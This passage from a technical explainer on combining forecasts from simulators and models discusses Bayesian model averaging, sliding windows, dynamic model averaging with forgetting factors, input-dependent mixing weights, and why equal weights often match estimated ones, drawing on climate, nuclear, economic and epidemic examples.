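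Some researchers now drop models whose climate sensitivity is outside the IPCC's range. Others have used BMA to choose weights that make the ensemble reproduce that range, which keeps every model in the forecast. Jiang and colleagues criticise this approach for depending on a predefined sensitivity instead of observations. Its supporters reply that sensitivity matters more for future warming than past temperatures do, and that the IPCC's range already reflects many kinds of observations. Such weights can't provide independent evidence about global warming, since they are chosen to reproduce the IPCC's assessment. They are mainly useful for extending that assessment to other quantities, such as rainfall.

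That step requires a further assumption, because a model can warm by the right amount and still get the change in rainfall wrong. The US Geological Survey's *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles* advises against selecting models on their skill at a single measure, since accuracy in one variable may not show that a model is reliable overall. It does accept that screening by climate sensitivity may be appropriate. *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* notes that the IPCC did not address whether discounting hot models is reliable for quantities other than global temperature. Its abstract answers the title's question with "It depends," and the paper examines several such quantities, including the change in global average rainfall.

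## Weights that change with time or conditions

Standard BMA gives each simulator one weight, regardless of the age of the observations or the forecast conditions. Some forecasters instead compute the weights from only the latest observations, some discount older observations gradually, and some let the weights depend on conditions such as place, season or temperature.

### A sliding window

Weather forecasters who use the 2005 method refit it every day to a sliding window of the most recent forecasts and observations. A short window lets the fit adapt quickly when weather patterns change or someone modifies the simulator, but a long one gives better estimates of the weights, the bias corrections and $\sigma$.

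Raftery and colleagues compared windows from 10 to 60 days in steps of 5, scoring every length on the same temperature forecasts. Lengthening the window from 10 to 25 days clearly reduced the RMSE and the CRPS. Beyond 25 days these scores hardly changed, but the 90% intervals kept widening and began to contain more than 90% of the observations. The researchers preferred a short window unless a longer one had a clear advantage, so they chose 25 days. They chose the same length for sea-level pressure. They expected other regions, variables and forecast ranges to need different lengths, and had no automatic way to choose one.

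This experiment is more informative about estimation than about adaptation. The fitted weights varied relatively little over the evaluation period, and a 60-day window gave about the same accuracy as a 25-day one, so there may have been little change to adapt to. The windows also covered more calendar days than their nominal lengths, because some days had no data. The 25-day window for the Packwood forecast ran from 16 April to 9 June, a span of 55 calendar days.

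An upgrade to the simulator is harder to handle. Suppose it removes a steady warm bias of 2 degrees, and the forecaster corrects each forecast by the average error over a 25-day window. Five days after the upgrade, 20 days in the window still come from the old version, so the correction makes the forecasts 1.6 degrees too cold. With a 60-day window they would be 1.8 degrees too cold, and the error would take 60 days to disappear instead of 25. A forecasting centre can avoid this by running the new version on past dates, if it has enough computing capacity.

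### Forgetting old evidence gradually

A 25-day window counts a 25-day-old observation in full and ignores a 26-day-old one. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) replaced this cut-off with a gradual discounting of older observations in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*. Their method, dynamic model averaging (DMA), lets the correct model change over time according to a Markov chain, in which the probability that each model is correct at the next step depends only on which model is correct at the current step.

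A full Markov chain for $K$ models needs $K^2$ transition probabilities, which is 289 for 17 models. DMA replaces them all with one number, the forgetting factor $\alpha$, usually slightly below 1. If $w_{k,t-1}$ is model $k$'s weight after observation $t-1$, the method has two steps:

$$\tilde w_{k,t} = \frac{w_{k,t-1}^{\alpha}}{\sum_j w_{j,t-1}^{\alpha}}, \qquad w_{k,t} \propto \tilde w_{k,t}\; p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_k).$$

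The first step moves the weights closer together, giving the weights $\tilde w_{k,t}$ used to forecast $y_t$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, weights of 0.96 and 0.04 become 0.95 and 0.05. The second step applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. If $\alpha$ is 1, the first step leaves the weights unchanged and DMA is ordinary BMA, computed one observation at a time.

Repeating the two steps, starting from equal weights, gives

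$$\log\frac{w_{1,n}}{w_{2,n}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha^{\,n-t}\, \log\frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_1)}{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_2)}.$$

Evidence that is $i$ steps old therefore counts $\alpha^i$ times as much as new evidence. With $\alpha = 0.99$, an observation from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

In the temperature example, each independent observation adds 0.105 on average to the log-odds in favour of the first simulator. Under ordinary BMA the log-odds grow without limit. Under DMA they settle at

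$$0.105\,(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.105}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ this is 1.05, which gives the first simulator a weight of 0.74. With $\alpha = 0.99$ it is 10.5, and the weight is almost 1. Sliding windows of 10 and 100 observations, respectively, would give the same averages.

If the two simulators then swap places, DMA takes about 7 steps to give the newly better one more weight when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and about 69 when it is 0.99. Ordinary BMA would need as many observations after the change as it had before. But a smaller $\alpha$ also makes the weights noisier. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, the log-odds vary around 1.05 with a standard deviation of about 1.05, so the worse simulator gets more weight roughly 16% of the time even without a change. When $\alpha$ is 0.99, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

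Raftery and colleagues also add a small constant, $0.001/K$, to each weight in the first step so that no weight reaches zero in the computer's arithmetic. Because the constant is added again at every update, it affects the result more than its size suggests. In the example with $\alpha = 0.99$, it raises the second simulator's long-run weight from about 0.00003 to 0.008.

### Predicting the thickness of a metal strip

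The researchers developed DMA for a cold rolling mill, a machine that squeezes metal strip to a target thickness. Operators want to predict the thickness of the metal now leaving the rollers, but the gauge measures it only 24 samples later, and samples are 4 centimetres apart. The usual tolerance is 10 microns either way.

The candidates were regressions, not simulators. Model 1 used the position and force of the rollers, and model 2 used the speeds and the incoming thickness. Both had a physical basis, while model 3 came from exploring the data and combined the incoming thickness, the roller position and the ratio of the speeds. A larger set of 17 models included every combination of the four basic measurements. DMA also updated each regression's coefficients, discounting old data at the same rate. The study used $\alpha = 0.99$, and values from 0.97 to 0.995 gave similar results.

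| Method | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Errors over 10 microns | Mean squared error, samples 201–19,058 | Errors over 10 microns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 243.6 | 86 | 26.2 | 989 |
| Model 2 | 345.5 | 118 | 26.8 | 914 |
| Model 3 | 77.5 | 46 | 20.7 | 523 |
| DMA, 3 models | 76.1 | 45 | 20.7 | 520 |
| DMA, 17 models | 68.9 | 42 | 20.6 | 519 |

With three models, DMA quickly found the best one and did about as well as if the operators had known it in advance. With 17 models, its mean squared error during the unstable start was 11% lower than model 3's. The researchers suggest that simple models helped before there were enough data to estimate the complex ones. However, the start consists of 175 samples from one strip. The comparison leaves out ordinary BMA and equal weights, so we can't tell how much the forgetting contributed.

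They then created artificial thickness data in which the right regression changed at sample 12,000. The right regression had the highest weight in 69% of samples before the change and 65% after it. In an artificial record where the right regression never changed, it had the highest weight in 73% of samples. Most of the shortfall from 100% is harmless, because the other models with appreciable weight contained the right one as a special case. But the shortfall also comes from allowing for changes that may not happen.

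The best forgetting factor depends on how fast the ranking changes. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) reports that extremely low values did well on rapidly changing data, but that DMA then behaves much like a sliding window and loses many of BMA's statistical properties. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* runs five versions of a forecast correction in parallel, from one that never adapts to one that adapts rapidly, and combines them by DMA. The weights can then shift towards faster or slower versions as data arrive, but someone still has to choose the forgetting factor for those weights.

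### When skill depends on conditions

In an earlier example, simulator A was more accurate on ordinary days and B on very hot ones. If 20% of days are very hot, using A on ordinary days and B on very hot ones would give a mean squared error of 0.85, against 1.00 for B alone. Neither a window nor DMA could achieve this, because hot and ordinary days may alternate within a week. The weights have to depend on the day's conditions, which the forecaster must also predict.

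Nuclear physicists have a stronger version of this problem, because many of their theories work only in a limited range. *Bayesian model mixing with multi-reference energy density functional* (2024) gives this as the reason for moving from BMA to Bayesian model mixing, in which the weights vary with the inputs $x$:

$$f_\dagger(x) = \sum_{k} w_k(x)\, f_k(x).$$

Phillips and colleagues call the combination $f_\dagger$ a supermodel. Nuclear TALENT's *Using Bayesian model mixing to open the model space* describes BMA as the special case in which the supermodel equals one of the candidates throughout the domain, and the only unknown is which one.

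Yannotty, Santner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Mixing Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, show how BMA fails on a small problem with a known answer:

$$f(x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2} - x^2u^4\right) du.$$

Here $x$ measures the strength of an interaction. When $x$ is small, $2.507 - 7.52x^2$ is a good approximation. It gives 2.43 at $x = 0.1$, where the true value is 2.44, but 0.63 at $x = 0.5$, where the true value is 1.94. A second approximation is accurate for large $x$ but diverges as $x$ approaches zero. BMA effectively selects the first because its overall error across the range is smaller, and so misses the true curve at large $x$, where the second is accurate.

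### Weights from regression trees

Yannotty and colleagues let the weights vary by using regression trees. A tree divides the inputs by yes-or-no questions, such as whether $x$ is below 0.3, and assigns a set of weights to each group. The final weights are the sum of contributions from many small trees:

$$\mathbf{w}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{g}(x; T_j, M_j).$$

Here $T_j$ contains the questions in tree $j$, and $M_j$ contains the tree's contributions to the weights. An algorithm proposes small changes to each tree and accepts or rejects them according to the fit and the prior. The prior favours shallow trees and weights between 0 and 1, but the weights may be negative and need not sum to 1.

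With 20 observations spread evenly between $x = 0.03$ and 0.50, the mixture had an RMSE of 0.005. Hierarchical stacking, an earlier method that requires the user to choose the general shape of the weight functions, had an RMSE of 1.95. Most of the difference came from the smallest values of $x$, where the second approximation diverges so fast that even a tiny weight on it causes a large forecast error. Between 0.1 and 0.5, hierarchical stacking had an RMSE of 0.07.

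The test is easy in one respect, because every value of $x$ is close to an observation. In a second problem, with two inputs and 80 observations, the errors were clearly larger in a corner where there were only two observations and both simulators were wrong.

Yannotty, Santner and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Climate Models using Bayesian Regression Trees and Random Paths*, changed the trees so that inputs near a dividing line can fall on either side at random. Averaging over both sides makes the weights change smoothly. On a similar problem with two inputs, this change cut the RMSE from 0.36 to 0.14, mainly by reducing overfitting in the corner where both simulators fail.

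They then combined eight CMIP6 models, with weights that depended on latitude, longitude, elevation and month. They fitted the weights to 45,000 temperatures from April, August and December 2014, and predicted temperatures at 259,200 grid points in each month. The RMSE was between 0.83 and 0.88 degrees, against 0.99 to 1.09 for weights from a neural network and 2.1 to 2.4 for weights that were linear functions of the inputs. All three mixtures beat every individual climate model. But the predictions were for the same three months used to fit the weights, so the test shows that the method can estimate temperatures between observed locations but doesn't show whether it can forecast another year.

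The method also estimates a discrepancy. After fitting the unrestricted weights $w_k(x)$, the researchers convert them to weights $u_k(x)$ that are non-negative and sum to one. The discrepancy is the difference between the two mixtures:

$$\delta(x) = \sum_k \big(w_k(x) - u_k(x)\big)\, f_k(x).$$

It shows where no ordinary average of the simulators matches the observations. In April 2014, three of the models together could reproduce the temperatures of Alaska and western Canada but left a noticeable discrepancy in the Rocky Mountains, where coarse models miss much of the detail.

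Applying the same weights in a warmer climate can change this discrepancy in ways that no physical reasoning supports. Suppose two simulators give 10 and 12 degrees at a place where the truth is 15. Unrestricted weights of 0.6 and 0.75 match the truth exactly. The closest ordinary average is 12, which leaves a discrepancy of 3 degrees. If both simulators later warm by 4 degrees, the same weights give 20.4, or 5.4 degrees of warming, because the discrepancy has grown to 4.4. That increase would be different if the temperatures were in kelvin. Yannotty and colleagues leave long-term forecasts to future work.

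### A test on nuclei measured later

Kejzlar, Neufcourt and Nazarewicz (2023), in *Local Bayesian Dirichlet mixing of imperfect models*, ran a test closer to real forecasting. They combined nine models of the energy needed to remove two neutrons from a nucleus, training the mixtures on 521 nuclei from a 2003 data table and testing their predictions on 59 others added in a 2020 table. Global mixtures used the same weights for every nucleus, while local mixtures used weights that depended on the numbers of protons and neutrons. The RMSEs are in millions of electronvolts.

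| Method | Training nuclei | Later nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| BMA | 0.38–0.40 | 0.32 |
| Global mixtures | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Local mixture, simple weights | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Local mixture, flexible weights | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The flexible local weights fit the training nuclei best but did slightly worse than global weights on the new ones. In the article's text, the local mixtures also rank above BMA on the new nuclei, but its table shows a smaller error for BMA. These differences are small for a sample of 59 nuclei. River forecasters who fitted separate weights for each range of flow similarly lost most of the extra gain in the validation period.

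Kejzlar and colleagues computed the BMA weights from only eight nuclei, because a large data set would have given one model nearly all the weight. They describe these nuclei as part of the training data in one place and part of the test data in another. If the eight were in the test data, BMA had an unfair advantage in the comparison.

The local mixtures had the best coverage, with intervals that contained close to the stated share of the new measurements. That may be worth a slightly larger average error to a user who cares mainly about the uncertainty.

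### Weights for each new case

*Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2025) keeps BMA's assumption that one candidate is right, but lets the right candidate vary with the input. The weight $w_k(x)$ is the probability that candidate $k$ is right for input $x$. A neural network learns these weights from past cases. Its training favours candidates that gave the observed outcomes a high probability and penalises weights that move far from the prior.

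The prior also depends on the input. It tends to be higher for the less confident candidate, because the formula adds up the log probabilities that a candidate assigns to all possible outcomes, and a candidate that assigns one of them a probability near zero gets a very low total. In one of the paper's examples, past inputs alone give the first of two candidates a prior probability of 0.83. For a new input where that candidate is much more confident than the other, its prior probability falls to 0.14. This guards against overconfidence, but it would also lower the prior probability of a candidate that was confident and correct.

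The researchers compared the method with four non-adaptive and four adaptive alternatives on simulated data, cancer drug responses, credit-card fraud and four standard benchmarks. The method did best on the first three, and its gains on the benchmarks were smaller. For bicycle rentals, its RMSE was 0.433, against 0.447 for BMA and 0.491 for equal weights. For Californian house prices, it was 0.024, against 0.025 for equal weights, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between runs. The candidates were machine-learning and statistical models, so these results are only indirect evidence about simulators. The method also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which is not true in a changing climate.

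### Conditions that nobody has observed

A sliding window or DMA assumes that recent skill will persist until the forecast date, which is a modest assumption for a forecast 48 hours ahead. For longer ranges, Raftery and colleagues mention raising the weights to the power $\alpha^d$ to forecast $d$ steps ahead, though they did not do so for the rolling mill. In the temperature example, if each step is a year, the first simulator's weight in a forecast 70 years ahead would be 0.50 with $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.99 with $\alpha = 0.99$. The forecast depends almost entirely on $\alpha$, and past data can help to choose $\alpha$ only if the ranking will change about as often in the future as it did in the past.

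Weights that depend on conditions allow the best simulator to change, but they still assume that the relationship between the conditions and each simulator's skill stays the same. This assumption fails if the relevant condition is missing from the inputs. In the earlier example where extra pollution offset greenhouse warming, the ranking of the simulators reversed although the temperature was unchanged. Weights based on temperature would have been the same in both periods, so they would have been wrong in the second.

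Adding the missing condition as an input helps only if the past record covers the values that condition will take. The likelihood depends on $w_k(x)$ only at observed inputs, so two weight functions that agree there fit the data equally well, even if they differ elsewhere. The method's built-in assumptions then determine the choice between them. If a region's hottest recorded day was 38 degrees and the forecast is for 43, regression trees would use the weights from their hottest group. The flexible weights of Kejzlar and colleagues would return to a long-range average, which is an equal split if the analyst sets the corresponding parameters to zero. These answers can differ a lot, and we can't tell which is right from observations at 38 degrees or below.

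Nuclear physics provides some evidence on how quickly learned corrections lose their value. The method in *Quantum-inspired Bayesian probability algorithm for nuclear mass predictions* (2025) corrects one model at a time instead of mixing several. It improved predictions near the edge of the measured region but became less reliable further out. For some nuclei near the drip lines, the limits beyond which a nucleus cannot hold another proton or neutron, it made the original model's predictions worse. This evidence comes from synthetic data because the real masses are unknown. In *Beyond Constant Error* (2026), Knight, Lalit and colleagues also use synthetic data, along with real measurements, to test their model combinations for unmeasured nuclei. Like perfect-model tests in climate science, tests on synthetic data can't reveal errors that those data don't include.

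Physicists can sometimes set weights without any observations. *From chiral EFT to perturbative QCD* (2024) combines theories of dense nuclear matter by giving more weight at each density to the theory with the smaller estimated error. In the simplest version, the weights are proportional to one over the squared error, so errors of 1 and 3 units give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each theory calculates its answer as a series of corrections, and the error estimate comes from how quickly these shrink. The weights can therefore be used at densities that no experiment has reached, if the error estimates are accurate at those densities. Climate and river simulators don't calculate their answers as a series of this kind, so they don't provide such estimates.

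## When equal weights forecast better

A plain average of the simulators needs no calibration data, and forecasters who do estimate weights often struggle to beat it. In the temperature example, the first simulator has an RMSE of 1.0 degree and the second 1.1. Suppose that neither has a bias, and that their errors are independent of each other. If the first simulator gets weight $w$, the weighted mean of their outputs has a mean squared error of

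$$w^2 \times 1.00 + (1-w)^2 \times 1.21.$$

The best weights, 0.55 and 0.45, give a forecast error of 0.548. Equal weights give 0.553, which is less than 1% higher. The likelihood weights from 30 observations, 0.96 and 0.04, give 0.92 because they nearly exclude the second simulator, whose errors would have cancelled some of the first one's. If the two simulators' accuracies later swap, the error with the likelihood weights rises to 1.11, while equal weights still give 0.553.

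This example violates BMA's assumption that one simulator is right. If the first simulator were right, its forecasts would differ from the observations only by measurement noise, and the second's would differ by the same noise plus its own error. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.91, and averaging could not cancel the shared noise. The table gives the mean squared error for that case, for independent errors, and for a case in between.

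| Correlation between errors | Best weights | Equal weights | Likelihood weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.97 |
| 0.91 (first simulator is right) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Equal weights cost 5% when the premise is true. When the errors are independent, the likelihood weights cost 67% compared with equal weights.

### Why averages do well

The plain average has an advantage that doesn't depend on any assumption about the errors. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, derives it for $K$ forecasts $f_k$ with average $\bar f$ and an observation $y$:

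$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the simulators' average squared error minus their spread. For the five corrected forecasts at Packwood, the average squared error was 22.1 and the spread 9.3, so the plain average had a squared error of 12.8. At least one simulator is always as close to the observation as the average is, and at Packwood three were closer. But the closest one changes with the place, the variable and the date, so a forecaster can't reliably pick it in advance.

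Combining ensembles also improves forecast distributions. Many ensembles are overconfident, meaning their distributions are too narrow and centred on the wrong value. Combining several of them widens the distribution and lets some of the errors in the centres cancel. In Weigel's simulated forecasts, combination improved overconfident ensembles but not well-calibrated ones. Even a poor simulator can improve the combination if overconfidence is its only fault, but it will make the combination worse if it misses something predictable, as a seasonal simulator does when it can't represent El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

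Weigel adds that a forecaster can often do as well by correcting the width and centre of one simulator's ensemble, because real simulators' errors are highly correlated and don't cancel fully.

### What wrong weights cost

Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010), in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, compared the possible gain from weighting with the possible loss. They combined two models in an idealised version of climate projection and varied how much better one was than the other. For each case they compared equal weights with the best weights, the worst possible weights and random ones. In many cases, the loss from inappropriate weights was larger than the possible gain from the best weights.

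The table shows why equal weights can forecast better for two unbiased simulators with independent errors. It gives the change in mean squared error compared with equal weights. Random weights are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Worse simulator's MSE, as a multiple of the better one's | Best weights | Random weights | All weight on the worse simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | −1% | +33% | +119% |
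| 2 | −11% | +33% | +167% |
| 4 | −36% | +33% | +220% |
| 9 | −64% | +33% | +260% |

Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce error by more than random weights increase it only when the ratio of the two simulators' mean squared errors is above about 3.7, so that one simulator's typical error is nearly twice the other's. Equal weights also beat the better simulator on its own when the ratio is below 3.

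Random weights are a fair comparison, even though nobody chooses them deliberately, because weights based on past performance are effectively random if past performance doesn't predict future performance. Weigel thinks climate projection may often be close to this case and recommends equal weights unless there is a clear relationship between what scientists observe and what they predict.

The danger is greatest when very few simulators receive most of the weight. Knutti (2017) describes this as the risk of betting on one model or a few. With 33 equally good simulators and independent errors, equal weights reduce the mean squared error to 0.03 times a single simulator's, and random weights reduce it to 0.06 times. With two simulators, the figures are 0.50 and 0.67. A scheme such as ClimWIP, whose largest weight among 33 models was 0.13, is therefore much less risky than one that gives a single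 simulator a likelihood weight of 0.96.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts do as well as carefully weighted ones. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after comparing forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. It seems puzzling because anyone who estimates weights could choose equal ones, so estimation should never do worse.

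*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to error in the estimated weights, based on simulations and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's studies. In the temperature example, estimating the best weight from $n$ independent observations adds about $0.55/n$ to the mean squared error. With 30 observations, the mean squared error is about 0.566 with estimated weights and 0.553 with equal weights. Estimated weights would need about 110 observations, or more than a century of annual data, to match equal weights.

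With $K$ simulators and $n$ observations, estimating all the weights by regression raises the mean squared error above its best possible value by a fraction of roughly $(K-1)/n$. For ten simulators and 90 observations, the increase is about 10%. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore the correlations between forecast errors when estimating weights. Ignoring them usually moves the weights away from the theoretical optimum, but it leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

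The largest gain that the best weights could achieve over equal ones is often too small to offset the error from estimating them, according to work by Graham Elliott cited in *Forecast combinations*. Equal weights are best if all the forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives similar conditions for mixtures of forecast distributions. If all the forecasts perform equally well on average, the best fixed weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement within the pool, and under a further condition these weights are equal.

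*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot easily distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. Both combinations use the same underlying models, and uncertainty about those models can obscure even a large difference due to the weights. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the two sets of weights are equally good.

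### Noise in the weights and changes in skill

A longer record reduces the estimation error, but it doesn't help if the simulators' relative skill changes. Suppose two simulators have mean squared errors of 1 and 4 and independent errors, and the record is long enough to identify the best weights exactly. Those weights, 0.8 and 0.2, give a mean squared error of 0.80, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. If the simulators swap places in the forecast period, the same weights give 2.60, while equal weights still give 1.25.

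The weights that were best in the past gain 0.45 over equal weights if nothing changes, but lose three times as much, 1.35, if the two simulators swap error variances. The past weights therefore beat equal weights on average only if the ranking has more than a 75% chance of persisting. This threshold is the same for any pair of simulators that might swap error variances, however different the variances are.

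In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) found in simulations that the simple average can beat complicated methods when the process generating the data changes. But they argue that estimation error and changing skill only partly explain the puzzle, and that analysts also use methods that don't match the situation.

Qian and colleagues use "combining for adaptation" for cases where one candidate is already about as good as any combination, so the aim is to find it. They use "combining for improvement" for cases where the candidates have different defects and a combination can beat them all. They place BMA among the methods for adaptation and regression weights among those for improvement. In the temperature example, adaptation is the right aim when the correlation is 0.91, and improvement is the right aim when the errors are independent.

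Aiming for improvement costs more data. For a large number $T$ of past cases, the unavoidable loss from estimating the best combination of $K$ forecasts is of the order of

$$\frac{K \log(1 + T/K)}{T},$$

while the loss from trying to match the best single forecast is of the order of $\log(K)/T$. With 10 forecasts and 200 cases, the first expression is about 13 times the second, although both leave out constant factors.

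The simple average can do badly when the aim should be adaptation. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the first forecast uses the true model and the second always predicts the long-run mean. Averaging the two adds a quarter of the predictable variance to the first forecast's mean squared error. If the predictable variance is eight times the noise variance, the simple average has three times the mean squared error of the first forecast.

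### Simulators of the economy

Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which simulate an economy from equations for the behaviour of households, firms and the central bank. In *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, Amisano and Geweke (2012) repeated their comparison of three models of the American economy, one of which is a DSGE model. They had previously chosen the best pool's weights with hindsight, but this time they updated the weights every quarter using only past data.

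The equally weighted pool assigned the actual outcomes a probability density 41.9% higher on average than the individual models did. The pool with updated weights did somewhat worse, and BMA did much worse. Amisano and Geweke attribute BMA's poor result to its assumption that one model is correctly specified, which tests of the three models clearly contradicted. They suggest that equal weights did well because all three models had already performed well in practical forecasting.

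Including the uncertainty about each model's parameters, instead of using only the most probable values, raised the density by 50.4% on average, a larger gain than combining the models gave.

Equal weights did worse with a more mixed set of simulators. In *Macroeconomic forecasting in the euro area using predictive combinations of DSGE models*, Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2023) combined six DSGE models that ranged from three equations to detailed descriptions of financial markets. They forecast growth, inflation and the interest rate up to the end of 2018. Besides equal weights, they tried dynamic model averaging and a prediction pool, both of which discount old evidence. They also tried Bayesian predictive synthesis and DECO, which let the weights drift at random over time and estimate the drift.

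The table gives the RMSE for the three series together, divided by the RMSE of one widely used DSGE model. The researchers estimated the DSGE models from the whole record up to each forecast for the columns marked "all data", and from only the latest 15 years for the others.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead, all data | 1 quarter ahead, 15 years | 4 quarters ahead, all data | 4 quarters ahead, 15 years |
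|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.061 | 1.005 | 1.070 | 1.066 |
| Dynamic model averaging | 0.926 | 1.018 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Prediction pool | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.985 | 1.007 |
| Predictive synthesis | 0.993 | 1.036 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| DECO | 0.941 | 0.951 | – | – |

Equal weights came last in three of the four columns, probably because the simulators differed a lot in quality. One quarter ahead, with all data, the simulators' RMSEs ranged from 0.889 to 1.246 on this scale, so the worst had about twice the mean squared error of the best. But in the second column, equal weights beat two of the four dynamic methods. The order of the dynamic methods also changed from column to column.

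Predictive synthesis did best four quarters ahead, although it gave the simulators fairly similar weights for much of the period. Its weights don't have to sum to one, so it can correct an error that all the simulators share. This may explain the gain better than any ranking of the simulators does. Čapek and colleagues conclude that no combination method is best for every variable and period. One quarter ahead, the simplest simulator, which has three equations, had a lower RMSE than all the combinations.

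Forecasts from people show a similar pattern. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to test weights based on past performance, regression weights and several other schemes. Few of them beat the plain average for economic growth or unemployment, but the evidence of a gain was stronger for inflation. Qian and colleagues note that the gains became less clear once the test included a period of financial crisis. The Bank of Canada's *The Accuracy of Short-Term Forecast Combinations* (2013) compared forecasts of Canadian output and found that weights based on past performance tended to help when the models' forecasts differed substantially.

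### Seasonal forecasts and epidemics

Seasonal forecasters get only one new case a year for each season, so they rely on hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons made with current simulators. Weigel describes a test on two European systems that forecast summer temperatures around the world one month ahead, with hindcasts covering about 40 years. Combining the systems with equal weights did substantially better than using either one alone. Weights fitted separately at each location did better still when fitted to 40 years of data, but worse than equal weights when fitted to less than 20 years.

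Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the CPC's ENSO Forecasts using Bayesian model averaging*, used a record between those two lengths, with hindcasts from 1982 to 2010. They forecast sea temperatures one to seven months ahead in the central tropical Pacific, where scientists use them to identify El Niño. They combined three statistical models with one simulator, CFSv2. They fitted the mixture weights separately for each three-month season and tested them on years withheld from the fit.

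The fitted weights gave a lower RMSE than the plain average in about 67% of the combinations of season and forecast range. The plain average tended to do better in winter, but by no more than about 0.05 degrees. Overall the difference was small, partly because the researchers had already corrected CFSv2's cold bias. The combinations overlap heavily, since neighbouring seasons share months and every combination uses the same 29 years, so the 67% is weaker evidence than it would be from independent tests.

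The weights reflected a real difference in skill among the four models. CFSv2 was the worst in winter, when its weight was close to zero, and the best in spring, when its weight reached 0.7 to 0.8. Its weight for the April–June season stayed high at every forecast range. Simulators can use recent observations from below the ocean surface, and Zhang and colleagues think this helps during spring, when El Niño is hard to predict. A physical reason like this makes it more plausible that the weights will still be appropriate in future years.

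During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams, some of which used simulators of disease transmission. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, compared equal weights with weights trained on past performance. Teams' relative performance was unstable over time, and some forecasts were occasionally far from the reported data. Ray and colleagues judged an equally weighted median of all the forecasts to be a good choice under these conditions. Trained weights could also help when some teams had a stable record of good performance.

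The median matters because a single extreme forecast can shift a plain average substantially. If five teams forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 deaths, the average is 292 and the median is 120.

### Copies, poor simulators and shared information

Equal weights also require judgement, because someone has to choose which simulators to include. Adding a third simulator with an RMSE of 3 degrees and independent errors to the temperature example raises the mean squared error of the simple average from 0.553 to 1.25, which is worse than using the first simulator alone. Qian and colleagues argue that the simple average looks robust in many published comparisons because experts had already removed the poor candidates. They add that researchers may be less likely to emphasise the simple average when it does badly. Fitted weights clearly beat the simple average in the Irish river tests, where all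 six simulators were included.

Near-copies distort an equally weighted average too. Suppose ten simulators are equally accurate, but nine make identical errors and the tenth's errors are independent of theirs. Equal weights give a mean squared error 0.82 times that of a single simulator. Giving the tenth simulator half the weight would reduce that ratio to 0.50.

Sometimes no set of weights on the individual forecasts is enough. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, considers $N$ forecasters who all see the same public information. Each also has some private information and combines the two sensibly. Averaging their forecasts cancels errors in the private information but leaves any error in the public information unchanged, so the average relies too heavily on the public information.

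With ten forecasters and an error variance of 1 for each piece of information, each forecast has a mean squared error of 0.50 and their average has 0.275. The best use of all the information would reduce this to 0.09, which could be achieved by giving the average a weight of 1.82 and a forecast based only on the public information a weight of −0.82. Simulators that share data or assumptions may have the same problem, but there is usually no separate forecast based only on what they share.

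### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between estimated and equal weights. If $\hat w$ is the estimated best weight for the first of two simulators, the forecaster can use

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + s\left(\hat w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the share of the distance from equality to keep. The value that minimises the expected squared error is

$$s = \frac{(2p - 1)\,\delta^2}{\delta^2 + v}.$$

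Here $\delta$ is the true distance of the best past weight from one half, $v$ is the variance of the estimate, and $p$ is the probability that the two simulators keep their ranking instead of swapping places.

In the temperature example with independent errors, $\delta$ is 0.047 and $v$ is about $0.25/n$. If the ranking is certain to persist, the forecaster should keep 21% of the estimated best weight's distance from one half with 30 observations, 50% with 110 and 73% with 300. If $p$ is 0.8, the share to keep with 30 observations falls to 13%, and it can't exceed 60% with any amount of data. The likelihood weight of 0.96 needs much more shrinkage than an estimated best weight does. Keeping about a tenth of its distance from one half gives 0.55.

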